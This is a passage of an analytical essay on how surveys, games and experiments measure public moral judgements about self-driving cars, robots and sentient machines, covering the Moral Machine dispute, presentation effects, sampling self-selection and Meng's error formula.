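The first study may slightly overstate support for equality because Bigman and Gray excluded 647 people who failed attention checks, one of which asked whether equal treatment had been among the options. Anyone who overlooked that option is very unlikely to have chosen it. But the exclusions cannot explain the result. Even if none of the excluded people would have chosen equality, the figure for men and women would still be about 77%, assuming the same proportion failed the checks in both versions.

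A second objection is that equal treatment sounded attractive because it was the only answer that did not mention killing. Bigman and Gray reworded that answer in their second study, with 843 Americans, to say that cars should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Large majorities still chose it for sex (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and social status (84.7%), but 53.1% now preferred to spare people who were crossing the road legally.

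In the third study, 993 Americans chose which of two cars should be allowed on the road. The first car's choices depended only on features of the situation, such as how many people it would kill and whether it would have to swerve. The second car's choices also depended on features such as people's age, sex and status. Of the participants, 89.9% chose the first car. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the second car combined several kinds of discrimination. Someone who wanted cars to save children first but objected to saving the rich before the poor would still have to reject it.

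Bigman and Gray also argue that if the Moral Machine had made users choose between black and white pedestrians, the totals might have revealed a racial bias, but this would not show that the public wants racist cars.

### The reply from the Moral Machine's authors

Awad, Dsouza and colleagues concede in *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles* that users could not state a preference for equality, but they point out that every dilemma varied at least two dimensions. A user who thought age should not matter could therefore ignore it and decide on other grounds. If everyone had done so, the data would have shown no preference about age.

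The AMCE cannot show how many users ignored age. An AMCE of 0.49 would result if every user spared the young about three times out of four. It would also result if 49% of users always spared the young and the other 51% ignored age, sparing each group about half the time. In the second case, most users would agree with Bigman and Gray's respondents that cars should ignore age.

In their reply, Awad and colleagues also criticise the wording of the equality option, noting that Bigman and Gray could just as accurately have described it as a car that "should indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". The second study used wording between this and the original, and the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The second study also drew on a different group of people, which may explain some of the drop, but the drop is large enough to suggest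 that the exact percentages depend heavily on phrasing.

After their 13 decisions, users could agree to answer further questions, and those who did saw a slider for each of the nine dimensions. The age slider, for example, had a baby at one end and an elderly person at the other, and a user could put it in the middle to treat the two equally. The reply reports previously unpublished data on the final slider positions of 585,531 users.

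The most common slider positions still favoured humans over pets, more lives over fewer, the young over the old and people crossing legally over jaywalkers. For sex, fitness, pedestrians against passengers and staying on course, the most common position was equality, and the dilemmas had also shown only weak preferences. The two measures clearly conflicted only on social status, where users tended to save high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly chose equal treatment on the slider. Awad and colleagues suggest that the dilemmas revealed an implicit bias that users would not want cars to act on.

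The sliders are also flawed because each one started at an estimate of the user's preference, based on the choices she had just made, rather than in the middle. People often stay close to a starting value, and some may have wanted to be consistent with their earlier answers. The researchers partly addressed this by looking separately at users who moved a given slider, and found much the same pattern. But users who moved a slider only slightly may still have been influenced by where it started.

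Bigman and Gray's strongest result is that people may not want a machine to follow the preferences they express in a forced choice. The finding on social status in Awad and colleagues' reply supports this. Awad and colleagues have the better case on the large preferences, at least among their own users, because these persisted when people could choose equality. Age remains in dispute because most of Bigman and Gray's respondents chose equality and the Moral Machine's users did not.

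The preference for humans over pets is the most relevant one to moral status, but Bigman and Gray did not test it. They explain their results by saying that people believe in treating human beings equally, and far fewer people believe in treating humans and pets equally. A third option would therefore probably change the answers about pets much less than it changed those about men and women. The slider results also suggest this, but they are the only evidence for it in the exchange. Neither side offers data on humans and robots.

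### What "equally" could mean

If a self-driving car is heading for a woman and can save her only by hitting a man, it cannot treat the two equally in the sense of sparing both, though it could toss a coin or stay on course. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025) argue in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles* that what people want is better described as impartiality than as equal treatment, meaning that a person's characteristics have no influence on the decision. Impartiality excludes some reasons for a choice, but the car still needs a rule to determine what it should do.

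They therefore replaced "treat equally" with one of three rules: choose at random, stay on course, or alternate between the two kinds of victim. Each of 102 participants answered nine dilemmas, and every option made clear who would die, which meets the reply's objection about wording. Participants chose the impartial rule 68% of the time. Staying on course was the most popular of the three (76%), followed by random choice (67%) and alternating (61%).

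Together with the earlier studies, these results suggest how far each preference for equality depends on the wording.

| Groups in the dilemma | "Treat equally" | "Without considering personal features" | A specific rule, with the deaths stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men and women | 97.9% | 92.6% | 89.5% |
| Young and old | 77.3% | 61.1% | 41.2% |

The first two columns come from Bigman and Gray's first and second studies, and the last comes from Paulo and colleagues. The samples differ and the last is small, so the wording may not explain all of the change. Still, support for ignoring sex hardly falls, while support for ignoring age falls from a large majority to a minority. Bigman and Gray therefore seem to be right that people want cars to ignore sex, and "The Moral Machine Experiment" seems to be right that many people want cars to favour the young.

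Even a specific rule does not reveal a person's reasons. Someone may choose to have the car stay on course because she wants it to be impartial, or because she thinks actively steering into a person is worse than failing to avoid one. Researchers who add an equality option also have to decide which rule it stands for. *When Machines Join the Moral Circle* (2025) used a version of the Moral Machine dilemma for group discussions and gave people the option of treating all lives equally, which it equates with a random choice. By Paulo and colleagues' figures, choosing randomly is not the most popular way to be impartial.

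### Answers that reject the question

All these formats assume that people accept the dilemma, and many do not. Researchers at the University of British Columbia discovered this by accident in an online survey on robot ethics. One question described a driverless train heading for five people and asked whether it should turn onto another track, where it would kill one person. Respondents could answer yes, neutral or no, and had to give a reason or choose one that someone else had written.

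Only 37% of respondents said yes. The legal scholar John Mikhail had reported 90% for a similar dilemma in which a human bystander controls the switch. The reasons respondents gave show that many were not weighing one life against five. Some of the most popular reasons were that the train should stop, or that its designers should have given it a way to stop. Other respondents blamed the people for being on the track. A few objected that the question had nothing to do with robot ethics. The researchers called such answers protest votes and at first gave the question little weight in their analysis.

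A student in the same group later gave other people the version with a human bystander. Almost half of them said yes and gave a reason that assumed nobody had to die. So wishful answers are not limited to questions about machines, although nobody in that survey blamed the victims. The comparison is rough because the two surveys reached different people and respondents could see and copy earlier reasons.

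On a site with two buttons, all of these people would have to press one. A person who thinks the train could brake would be recorded as favouring or opposing the sacrifice, depending on which button she pressed. The same problem would arise in a dilemma with robots as victims. Some people may save the human because they do not believe that a robot could be sentient, or because they assume that its owner has a backup. They have not answered the question about moral status, unlike someone who saves the human because she thinks a sentient robot matters less.

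### Text, pictures and virtual reality

The way researchers present a dilemma can also change the answers. *The Science Fiction Science Method* (2025) ranks ways of simulating the future by how realistic they are. It places the Moral Machine, which uses simple drawings, just above written descriptions and below virtual reality and physical simulations.

*Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (Pucci and Gagliardi, 2025), a review of 29 papers, reports the largest differences between VR and survey responses for the footbridge dilemma, where the only way to save five people is to push a man in front of a trolley. In one experiment, 70% of people pushed him in VR, while only 20% endorsed doing so in a survey. But the question differed as well as the medium. People in VR had to act, while those surveyed judged what was right, and people may do on impulse what they would condemn on reflection.

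The differences are often smaller in other studies. In another experiment on the footbridge dilemma, 43% sacrificed the man in VR and 31% in text. In the ordinary trolley problem, where people only operate a switch, one study found that 95% sacrificed one person in VR and 76% in text, and another found 82% and 77%. Not all of the effect comes from the change from reading to acting. In a study that compared two kinds of simulation, 89% sacrificed one person to save more when the scene surrounded them, and 67% did when it appeared on a desktop screen.

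The medium may matter less for driving dilemmas, which are the closest to the Moral Machine. Pucci and Gagliardi describe two experiments, with 178 people in total, that varied the display and the realism of the scene. Neither made much difference, and people preferred to save more lives and younger people in every version. The Moral Machine's drawings are therefore probably not the main reason for its strongest results.

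Presentation can still affect which considerations people regard as important. In *Moral Attribute Elicitation for Automated Vehicles*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) showed 204 people, mostly students, traffic scenes as either black-and-white drawings or 3D animations, and asked them to rate the relevance of ten considerations from 1 to 5. In scenes with little danger, the animation group gave slightly more weight than the drawing group to physical harm (3.77 against 3.58) and much less to preserving the car (3.11 against 3.81). In dangerous scenes, the animation group gave more weight to whether a pedestrian was responsible for the risk. Gros and colleagues tested the groups about a year apart and did not assign people randomly, so the medium may not be the only cause of these differences.

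Unusually, their questionnaire asks about damage to the car. But the researchers define preserving the car in terms of how damage would harm its owner, so a high rating does not show concern for the machine itself.

More realism can affect different judgements in different ways. In *Goodness behind a wheel*, Cecchini, Pflanzer and colleagues (2026) asked participants to judge drivers in ordinary traffic, with nobody's life at stake. The drivers varied in character, obedience to traffic rules and involvement in collisions. One study compared text with desktop video among professional ethicists, and another used immersive 360-degree scenes with ordinary people. The driver's character strongly affected judgements throughout, but the format strengthened some effects and weakened others. Cecchini and colleagues suggest that different formats suit different kinds of moral information.

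None of the experiments in Pucci and Gagliardi's tables had a robot among the possible victims, so they did not measure how much a robot's appearance in VR affects people's willingness to save it.

### Five sentient robots

In July 2022, the programmer Neal Agarwal released *Absurd Trolley Problems*, a popular browser game. Its dilemmas range from the classic to the ridiculous and include machines on the track. After each choice, the game shows how many other players agreed, as Know Your Meme's *Test Your Touch With Humanity In 'Absurd Trolley Problems' Browser Game* (2022) reported.

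In level 18, called "I am Robot", a trolley is heading for five sentient robots, and the player can pull a lever to divert it and kill one human instead. Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Pull or Not to Pull?*, collected the game's results on 16 June 2025 to compare people's choices with those of language models. Of 8,771,610 votes on this level, 15% were to pull the lever. On the first level, which has five people in place of the robots, 73% of votes were to pull it.

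85% of players declined to pull a lever that would save five sentient robots but kill a human. The table that Ding and colleagues print mentions the robots but leaves out the human on the other track, so a reader could wrongly conclude that these players would not pull the lever even if no one would be killed.

The result suggests that most players put one human before five sentient robots, but it does not show that they think the robots have no moral status. As with the dogs, a player who counts each robot as a tenth of a human would do nothing. Some players also object to killing one person to save any others. On the first level, 27% of votes were for doing nothing even with five people on the track, and players who voted that way because of this objection would do the same for robots, whatever they thought of them. Level 18 also had 43% fewer votes than the first level, so many players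 had probably quit by then.

The 15% who saved the robots are no easier to interpret, because many players are joking. The game is comic and ends by congratulating the player on having solved philosophy and showing a "kill count", which counts the five robots as five kills. On another level, the player can save a man's life, but an Amazon package will then arrive late, and 23% of votes were for letting him die. Since so many players chose this, the 15% could all have sacrificed a person for the robots without caring about robots.

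A better question, modelled on that level, would be a choice between five sentient robots and a late parcel. A player would need to give the robots only a little weight to pull the lever. The 23% who let the man die would roughly indicate how many players to discount because they are joking or refuse to intervene. If many more than 23% let the robots die, this would be some evidence that players give even sentient robots very little moral consideration.

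## How the description of the machine changes the answer

Agarwal states that the robots in level 18 of *Absurd Trolley Problems* are sentient, so players do not have to work out whether a robot could feel anything. In *Detroit: Become Human*, hours of scenes of androids grieving and panicking establish that they are sentient.

### What sparing a fictional android can show

When a story establishes that an android feels pain, a player's choice to spare it shows at most that she thinks a machine would matter morally if it could feel. The choice is very weak evidence of whether she thinks any existing AI system feels anything. She could spare the android and still be sure that today's chatbots feel nothing.

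A simple model shows how much this leaves open. Suppose that a person gives a system consideration in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be sentient:

consideration = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *n*

Here *p* is the probability she assigns to the system being sentient, *c* is the consideration she would give it if she knew it was sentient, and *n* is the consideration she would give it if she knew it wasn't. A choice about a fictional android is evidence only about *c*. Two players might both have a *c* of 0.8, on a scale where a human gets 1, and an *n* of 0 because they don't care about machines without feelings. One thinks there is a 1% chance that a chatbot feels something, and the other thinks there is a 50% chance. They make the same choice in the game, but the second gives the chatbot fifty times as much consideration as the first (0.4 against 0.008). Some people probably don't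 multiply in this way. They may ignore the possibility of sentience until it seems likely enough and then treat it as certain, and their choice in the game isn't evidence of where they draw that line either.

The conditional judgement is still useful for some policy questions. A government might want to know which protections people would support if scientists came to agree that a certain system suffers. It might also want to know whether the public would pay for research into whether it does, since people who would care about a sentient machine have a reason to want to know whether they own one. The judgement does not help a government decide whether a company may delete a chatbot today, or how confident regulators should be before they act. It also applies only to the treatment shown in the scene, so a player who would not shoot an android may still see no reason to pay it wages.

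The androids in *Detroit* feel, but they also have actors' faces, protect children and run from armed men. A player's choice therefore supports a claim closer to "if a machine feels, looks like a person and behaves decently, it matters" than to "if a machine feels, it matters". To find out which of these conditions people respond to, researchers have to change the description of the machine and keep the rest of the question the same.

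### Robots with feelings in the sacrifice dilemma

Nijssen, Paulus and colleagues varied how human a robot seemed in a dilemma where people could sacrifice it to save a group of humans. According to Radboud University's press release, *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019), people found the dilemma harder the more human the robot seemed. They were less likely to sacrifice the robot when the researchers presented it as a conscious being with its own thoughts, experiences, pain and emotions.

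That description combines several capacities, but the capacity to feel seems to have made the difference. The Outline, an online magazine, reported that a robot's rational capacities mattered little, but that people were more willing to let anonymous strangers die in place of a robot that got hungry. *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?* (Ladak, Harris and Anthis, 2024) describes an experiment by Lee and colleagues that found a similar pattern without a dilemma. People gave more moral consideration to robots that could feel, but the capacity to think and reflect had no effect.

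Comparing two descriptions removes one problem with the trolley games. Someone who refuses on principle to sacrifice anyone will spare the robot whether or not it is described as having feelings, so she raises both figures equally and leaves the difference between them unchanged. That difference shows that the robot's feelings matter to some people, but not that most people would save a sentient robot and let the humans die.

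Nijssen's own concern was practical. She pointed out that people build robots to help them, and that a human-looking robot can provoke feelings and behaviour that get in the way. If a rescue worker hesitates to send a robot into a burning building because it has a face, the robot is much less useful.

### Comparing 11 features

The sacrifice experiments vary only a few features, so they cannot show how much feelings matter compared with features such as good manners or a human body. Ladak and colleagues compared 11 features in a conjoint experiment, a market research method in which people choose between products whose features vary at random. They recruited 1,163 Americans online and showed each of them 13 pairs of "artificial beings". Each description listed seven of the 11 features, and participants chose which being it would be more morally wrong to harm.

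The table shows each feature's average effect on the chance that participants chose a being. These are average marginal component effects (AMCEs), the statistic that the Moral Machine's researchers used.

| Feature of the artificial being | Compared with | Effect (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Acts on moral judgements to a great extent | Not at all | +23.7 |
| Expresses emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +22.1 |
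| Recognises emotions to a great extent | Not at all | +18.4 |
| Cooperates with humans to a great extent | Not at all | +17.6 |
| Has a human-like body | No body | +15.9 |
| Tries to avoid damage to a great extent | Not at all | +12.2 |
| Communicates in human language to a great extent | Not at all | +11.3 |
| Behaves autonomously to a great extent | Not at all | +10.6 |
| Has a robot-like body | No body | +6.6 |

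Greater intelligence also helped by about 8 points, and a more complex program by about 9. A being whose purpose was entertainment did 11.5 points worse than one that provided companionship.

No single feature determined which being participants chose. They had to choose one being from each pair, so the average being won half of its comparisons. An effect of 22.1 percentage points means that beings that expressed no emotions won about 39% of their comparisons, while very emotionally expressive beings won about 61%.

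Moral judgement and emotion expression have the largest effects, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The high rank of moral judgement and cooperation is surprising if people care about machines only for what the machines can feel. Ladak and colleagues suggest that people see AI as a threat and give it moral consideration only if it means well. Or people may take a capacity for moral judgement as a sign of a rich inner life. The experiment can't separate these explanations because the researchers deliberately described behaviour rather than feelings. They wrote that a being "expresses emotions" rather than that it feels them, since some people think no machine could. Participants could infer feelings from the behaviour or not.

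Like the Moral Machine, the experiment offered no neutral answer, so someone who thinks nobody can wrong a machine still had to choose 13 times. They may have picked whichever being sounded more human. The results therefore rank features but do not show how much moral consideration people give to a being that has them.

These results suggest that the androids in *Detroit* are an unusually favourable case. Kara has all five features at the top of the table. A chatbot can express emotions in text and cooperate, but it has no body. The difference between a human-like body and a robot-like one is about 9 points, so Quantic Dream could probably have reduced the number of players who spare an android by giving it a metal shell without changing its feelings. People who use the game's figures as evidence about AI in general would then have reached a different conclusion, even though the players were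 the same.

### From one sentient machine to AI in general

The experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* come closest to testing whether a judgement about one fictional machine carries over to others. The researchers wrote contrasting descriptions of a fictional office assistant called Corion, which either enjoyed a cool breeze and stayed content for hours afterwards or felt nothing when the breeze came. All participants then read that Corion's boss blamed it for a mistake and made it work overtime.

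In the experiment on sentience, the description of Corion strongly affected how sentient the 256 participants thought it was. On average, they rated its sentience at 6 out of 100 if they had read that it felt nothing and 69 if they had read that it could feel. Moral consideration changed far less. On a seven-point scale, those who read that Corion could feel agreed only about 0.4 points more that considerations of fairness apply to robots and AIs. They agreed about 0.3 points more that robots and AIs deserve respect and similar treatment. This second difference could be due to chance, although two larger experiments with 741 and 1,451 people found clear effects on the same measure.

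The small effect is better evidence that people's judgements about one sentient machine mostly don't extend to other machines than that people care little whether a machine can feel. The questions about sentience concerned Corion, while the questions about fairness and respect concerned robots and AIs in general. Learning that Corion has feelings is no reason to think that other machines do, so a participant could consistently care a great deal about Corion and give the same answers as before about everything else. The judgements of a player who has grown fond of Kara probably don't extend much to other machines either.

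Writers who describe an AI as acting by itself may lead readers to imagine that it has feelings, even if the description never mentions them. In a separate experiment, 254 people read either that Corion could set its own goals and turn itself on, or that it could do neither. Neither text mentioned feelings, but those who read about the independent Corion rated its sentience about 30 points higher. This effect nearly disappeared when a text said that the independent Corion felt nothing.

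Describing Corion as sentient reliably increases moral consideration but has no consistent effect on opinion about regulation. The description increased support for bans on advanced AI in one experiment, reduced it in the next and made no difference in the last. The researchers suggest that the release of ChatGPT, which came between the first two of these experiments, may have changed the context.

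### Readers who reject the premise

A conditional judgement depends on people accepting what the story tells them, and many do not. In another online experiment, researchers asked 400 Americans to imagine computer simulations of entire human beings and told them that these digital humans would have exactly the same capacity to suffer as biological ones. Participants then rated that capacity on a scale where 100 meant "as capable as a typical human". Anyone who accepted the description should have answered 100, but the average was 54.

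Asked how bad it would be to harm various beings compared with a typical human, the same people gave digital humans 44 out of 100 and chimpanzees 84. Much of the gap between 44 and 100 probably reflects disbelief that digital humans could suffer, rather than prejudice against digital minds. People who doubted that digital humans could suffer also tended to think it less bad to harm them.

As in the trolley dilemmas, a player who shoots an android may not believe that it feels, whatever the script implies. Researchers could then mistake her choice for a rejection of a principle she holds. To avoid this, they could ask players right after the scene whether they thought the android could suffer, and analyse the choices of those who said yes separately.

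### When the question changes the attitude

In the second part of the experiment on digital humans, half of the participants held a four-round conversation with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o, which tried to persuade them that harming a digital human would be as bad as harming a biological one. Their average rating of the harm rose from 44 to 57, and their rating of digital humans' capacity to suffer rose from 54 to 64, which suggests that the model persuaded them partly by making the premise more believable. The other half had a similar conversation about chimpanzees, and their rating of harm to chimpanzees rose from 84 to 88, though it had less room to rise.

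Some of the change may not be real. After the conversation, the researchers showed participants their original answers and invited them to revise any that no longer reflected their views. Participants could easily guess what the researchers were looking for, and some may have changed their answers to match. The researchers planned to question the same people again about a month later to see how much of the change had lasted.

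A game that spends hours on the sufferings of androids could have a similar influence on players as they make their choices. *From Pixels to Principles* (Boch 2025) reports two studies of this with *Detroit*. In the first, 35 students in Ireland played two of Kara's chapters and answered five questions before and after, taken from the game's own opinion survey. The researchers scored "no" as 0, "don't know" as 1 and "yes" as 2. The average score rose from 0.54 to 1.11 for whether students would let an android take care of their children, and from 1.06 to 1.29 for whether machines could one day develop consciousness. Answers about surgery by machine, a relationship with an android and the threat from technology did not change significantly. Boch and her co-authors note that the shifts match the plot, in which Kara looks after a child.

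The researchers also give weight to the finding that belief in machine consciousness rose significantly only among the 18 students whose second chapter dealt with the subject. But those students gained about 0.22 points, and the overall averages imply that the other 17 gained about 0.24, so the study gives no reason to credit that chapter with the increase. The study also had no comparison group that did not play, so some of the change may come from answering the same questions twice.

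The second study addresses moral status more directly. Fifty volunteers played the chapter in which Kara does the housework. Half then played the chapter in which she can rescue Alice from her father, and the other half played a calmer one in which Kara and Alice look for shelter. The rescue group felt more attached to Kara and were more open to having an android as a partner. When asked how people should treat androids, on a scale from tools (0) through pets (50) to humans (100), the two groups did not differ significantly. With only 25 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a modest effect. They also assigned the more experienced *Detroit* players to the rescue chapter, so the differences they did find may reflect earlier play.

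Factual material can influence people too. Küster et al. (2020), in *I saw it on YouTube*, found that seeing advanced robots in online videos affected people's attitudes towards future AI.

Boch's studies measured attitudes within minutes of playing, and the reported results of the conversation experiment come from straight after the conversation, so the researchers may have recorded a mood instead of an attitude. Telling the two apart requires a third measurement some weeks later and a comparison group that spends the same time on an unrelated game. Suppose players' average concern for machines is 40 out of 100 before *Detroit*, 60 just after it and 42 a month later, while the comparison group stays at 40 throughout. Most of the effect was then momentary, and choices made during the game would overstate how much those players normally care about machines. If the players' average a month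 later is 58 instead, the game has changed their attitude.

If playing *Detroit* had a lasting effect on players' attitudes, their choices would be better evidence about players but worse evidence about everyone else, because people who have never played it would lack the attitude it produced. The choices could still help forecast public opinion if many people come to see such stories or live with such machines.

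### Whether vivid description informs or distorts

The answers people give before playing may not be the right ones to measure. Someone who has never thought about owning a being that can suffer may answer a survey question without picturing what it involves, and a good story could help her picture it. *Detroit Become Human as Philosophy* similarly argues that the game stimulates players' moral reasoning, including about which beings are moral patients. *Why Care About Robots?* (2018) criticizes "distant" reasoning about an entity's properties and recommends starting from philosophical and artistic work. In the same way, a juror who has seen photographs of an injury is not obviously a worse judge of it than one who has read a line in a medical report, although courts do exclude some photographs for fear that they will inflame the jury.

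If vividness informs people, it should affect them more when the facts it makes clear are morally relevant. Grundke, Stein and Appel (2022) report a relevant experiment in *Improving Evaluations of Advanced Robots by Depicting Them in Harmful Situations*. They told 559 people either that a robot could think and feel or that it was a simple tool. Participants then watched a 50-second video of a humanoid robot. In one version it stacked boxes, and in the other a man knocked the boxes away from it with a hockey stick and then pushed it to the ground. Among people told that the robot could feel, average empathy was 2.31 out of 5 after the peaceful video and 3.54 after the violent one. Among those told that it was a tool, the figures were 2.39 and 3.34.

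The violence therefore had almost as much effect on people who knew the robot was a tool. The researchers had excluded anyone who misremembered the description, so forgetfulness cannot explain this. It looks like distortion, at least of empathy. But in a second experiment, with 396 people, Grundke and colleagues also conveyed the robot's mind through the video. Empathy was then about 0.6 points higher for the robot with a mind than for the tool, and only about 0.3 points higher when the robot came to harm. Viewers seem to respond to a robot's capacities when they can see them, which favours the idea that vivid description informs. The researchers did not ask participants in either experiment how people ought to treat the robot, and people can feel empathy for an object without thinking it has been wronged.

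A better test would ask for moral judgements and use two equally vivid stories. In one, an android hides its pain from a family that mistreats it. In the other, an android without feelings fakes pain to get money from a family that loves it. Each participant would see both stories, half in one order and half in the other. If the stories inform people, the order should matter little, since everyone ends up with the same material. If people side with whichever story they saw last, the stories are swaying them without informing them. Researchers could also explain afterwards how the music and camera work produced sympathy, and ask players whether they stood by their choices.

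Whether naming a robot distorts people's judgement of it depends on which account of moral status is correct, and no experiment on people's reactions can settle that. *Why Care About Robots?* describes an experiment by Kate Darling in which people watched small toy robots called Hexbugs and then had to smash them. They hesitated significantly longer when the experimenters had given the robot a personal name or a lifelike backstory. If moral status depends on sentience, the name should make no difference, because it adds nothing to what a robot can feel. *Why Care About Robots?* rejects that view and treats ethics as a matter of relationships and their history, and naming a robot may be how a relationship with it starts.

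## Who plays, and in which countries

In the experiments with office assistants and Hexbugs, researchers decided whom to invite, but the samples from *Detroit: Become Human* and the Moral Machine consist of people who took part on their own initiative. This self-selection can distort a result even when every player chooses sincerely.

### From the public to the players

A person's choice appears in *Detroit*'s world statistics only if they own a suitable console or computer, hear of the game, want a story about androids, pay for it, play as far as the relevant scene and connect to the internet. Each of these requirements distorts the result only if people who would spare an android meet it at a different rate from people who would not.

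In an invented example, a million people sympathise with androids and another million do not.

| Filter | Sympathisers who pass | Sympathisers left | Others who pass | Others left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own a suitable device | 20% | 200,000 | 20% | 200,000 |
| Hear of the game | 50% | 100,000 | 50% | 100,000 |
| Want a story about androids | 20% | 20,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Pay for it | 50% | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
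| Play to the end | 80% | 8,000 | 70% | 3,500 |
| Be online | 90% | 7,200 | 90% | 3,150 |

Sympathisers are half of this public but 70% of the players whose choices the game records. The first two filters cause no bias because they remove 90% of each group. Most of the bias comes from the third filter, which sympathisers are twice as likely as others to pass.

In practice, several factors affect who plays, and they may not all bias the sample in the same direction. Console owners may be younger and richer than other people, and some countries have few of them. Price cuts and free downloads bring in people who would never have sought out such a story, which should weaken the bias toward those who would. Others may buy the game for its action scenes and care less about androids than the average person does.

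*Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025), a study of how people in the United States perceive various AI systems, found that participants who were more familiar with AI also tended to see the systems more as moral patients, beings that people can wrong. If players of android games know more about AI than the general public does, their choices probably overstate the public's concern for machines.

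### Who used the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine had fewer filters on who played. It was free, worked on a phone, and took little time to complete a session of 13 dilemmas. Dropping out was a minor problem, since *Reporting Summary* (Rahwan, 2018) lists 2.86 million completed sessions, which would account for more than nine-tenths of all the decisions.

The site spread largely because users shared their results with friends, who tend to resemble each other in age, education and interests. It had attracted 2.3 million people by December 2017, far more than a survey firm could have recruited. The site was only in English for its first months, so early users in Brazil or Japan had to be able to read English. Awad and colleagues added nine languages between November 2016 and March 2017.

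About 586,000 users gave their age and sex, and 27% of them were women. If the other users were similar, men were more than two and a half times as likely as women to take part. Most users had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties.

Awad and colleagues reply that the sample may still represent a "population of interest", the technology enthusiasts who are most likely to have opinions about self-driving cars and to buy them first. This defence is reasonable for predicting what early customers will accept. It is much weaker for laws, which also apply to pedestrians who never buy such a car. It would be weaker still for the moral status of AI, because being interested in technology doesn't give someone a greater say in what a society owes to machines.

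### What reweighting can correct

Post-stratification reweights a sample so that its known characteristics match the population's. Analysts divide people into cells, such as women over 65 with a low income and no degree, and weight each person by the cell's share of the population divided by its share of the sample. If a cell holds 4% of the population and 0.5% of the sample, each person in it counts eight times.

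Awad and colleagues did this for American users who had completed the demographic survey. They divided people into 300 cells, using six age groups, two sexes, five income levels and five levels of education. There were users in 280 of the cells, and the researchers dropped the other 20, which held less than 4% of the people in the census data. The weights made little difference except to the preference for sparing pedestrians, and the five strongest preferences kept their order.

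This result offers limited reassurance, because reweighting by age or sex can change an average only if answers differ by age or sex. On the Moral Machine they hardly did. Men and religious users favoured humans over pets somewhat more than other users did, for example, but no demographic group reversed any of the nine preferences. Reweighting would therefore have changed the averages little, whether or not the sample differed from the public in some other way.

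Suppose that a quarter of men and a quarter of women are science fiction fans, and that 90% of fans and 50% of everyone else would spare an android. Then 60% of the public would spare it. If 80% of the players are fans, 82% of the players would spare it. Reweighting the players by sex would not change that figure, because male and female players answer alike. To correct it, researchers would have to ask the players whether they are fans and find out what share of the population are fans.

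Awad and colleagues acknowledge that post-stratification assumes the women who visited the site resemble the women who did not. They also found that users who took the optional survey had similar preferences to the full set of users. This is mildly encouraging, because keener volunteers did not differ much from less keen ones, but all of them had chosen to visit the site. They did not attempt post-stratification for the other 129 countries.

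### How much error self-selection causes

Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, gives an exact formula for the difference between the average answer in a sample and the average in the population:

error = ρ × √((N − n)/n) × σ

Here *N* is the number of people in the population, *n* is the number who took part, and σ is the standard deviation of answers in the population. The correlation between taking part and the answer a person gives or would give is ρ. It is positive if people with higher answers are more likely to take part, and zero if taking part is unrelated to the answer.

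The formula follows from algebra. Let *R* be 1 for people who took part and 0 for everyone else, and let *G* be each person's answer. The sample average is the population average of *R* × *G* divided by *n*/*N*, the population average of *R*. Subtracting the population average of *G* leaves the covariance of *R* and *G*, divided by *n*/*N*. This covariance is the correlation of *R* and *G* times their standard deviations, which are √((*n*/*N*)(1 − *n*/*N*)) for *R* and σ for *G*. Dividing the standard deviation of *R* by *n*/*N* gives √((*N* − *n*)/*n*).

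The identity holds however people came to take part, but only if their recorded answers are sincere. Players who spare an android only to see what happens next therefore add a separate error.

For the Moral Machine, *n* is 2.3 million. Let the population be 5 billion people, roughly all the world's adults, and consider a question on which they divide equally, so that σ is 0.5. Assume also that ρ is 0.005, which most researchers would dismiss as no correlation at all. Then:

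error = 0.005 × √((5,000,000,000 − 2,300,000)/2,300,000) × 0.5 ≈ 0.005 × 46.6 × 0.5 ≈ 0.117

The sample would be wrong by about 12 percentage points. The typical error of a random sample of *m* people is σ/√*m*, which is 12 points when *m* is about 18, so on this question 2.3 million volunteers would be about as informative as 18 people drawn at random. An analyst who ignored self-selection would still report a 95% margin of error of less than a tenth of a point.

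Nobody has measured this correlation for the Moral Machine, so the figure of 0.005 is an assumption. Meng uses it because he estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between answering a large American survey in 2016 and supporting Donald Trump. In a survey of 1% of eligible American voters, also about 2.3 million people, a correlation of that size produces an error of about 2.5 percentage points, which is typical of a random sample of 400.

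Applying the same correlation to the whole world is a stronger assumption than it seems, because it requires a larger difference in response rates. On an evenly divided question, people on one side would be about 1.1 times as likely to respond as people on the other in the American case, but 1.6 times as likely in the Moral Machine example, with 57 in every 100,000 taking part on one side and 35 on the other. If the ratio stayed at 1.1, the error would again be about 2.5 points. But a ratio of 1.6 is plausible, at least for opinions that go with an interest in technology, because the site seems to have attracted men at more than two and a half times the rate of women.

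The site's users spared the young about 75% of the time, so even if that figure were off by 12 points, most of the world would still favor sparing them. But users preferred the car to stay on course only about 53% of the time, and an error of that size could easily reverse that result.

Researchers cannot estimate ρ from the sample alone, because everyone in it took part. Meng could estimate it for Trump voters only after the election had shown how many there were. There will never be a similar count of the people who think a sentient robot matters morally, so the best available check is a survey with a carefully drawn random sample.

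### When large surveys misled

Survey answers about COVID-19 vaccination in the United States in 2021 could be checked against an official count, which isn't possible for answers to moral questions. Three surveys asked adults whether they had received a vaccine, and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), a government agency, counted the doses.

Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues compared three surveys with official vaccination figures in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*. A survey of Facebook users, with about 250,000 responses a week, put the share of vaccinated adults at 70% by late May, when the true figure was 53%, according to Harvard Gazette's *Vaccination surveys fell victim to big data paradox Harvard researchers say* (2021). The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses every two weeks, was 14 points too high. A survey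 by the news site Axios and the polling firm Ipsos had only about 1,000 responses a week, but its margin of error included the official figure in 10 of 11 waves.

Bradley and colleagues estimate that in April the Facebook survey was no more accurate than a random sample of fewer than ten people. The correlation between responding and being vaccinated stayed below 0.01, so 0.005 is a plausible size for such correlations, at least in a population as large as the United States.

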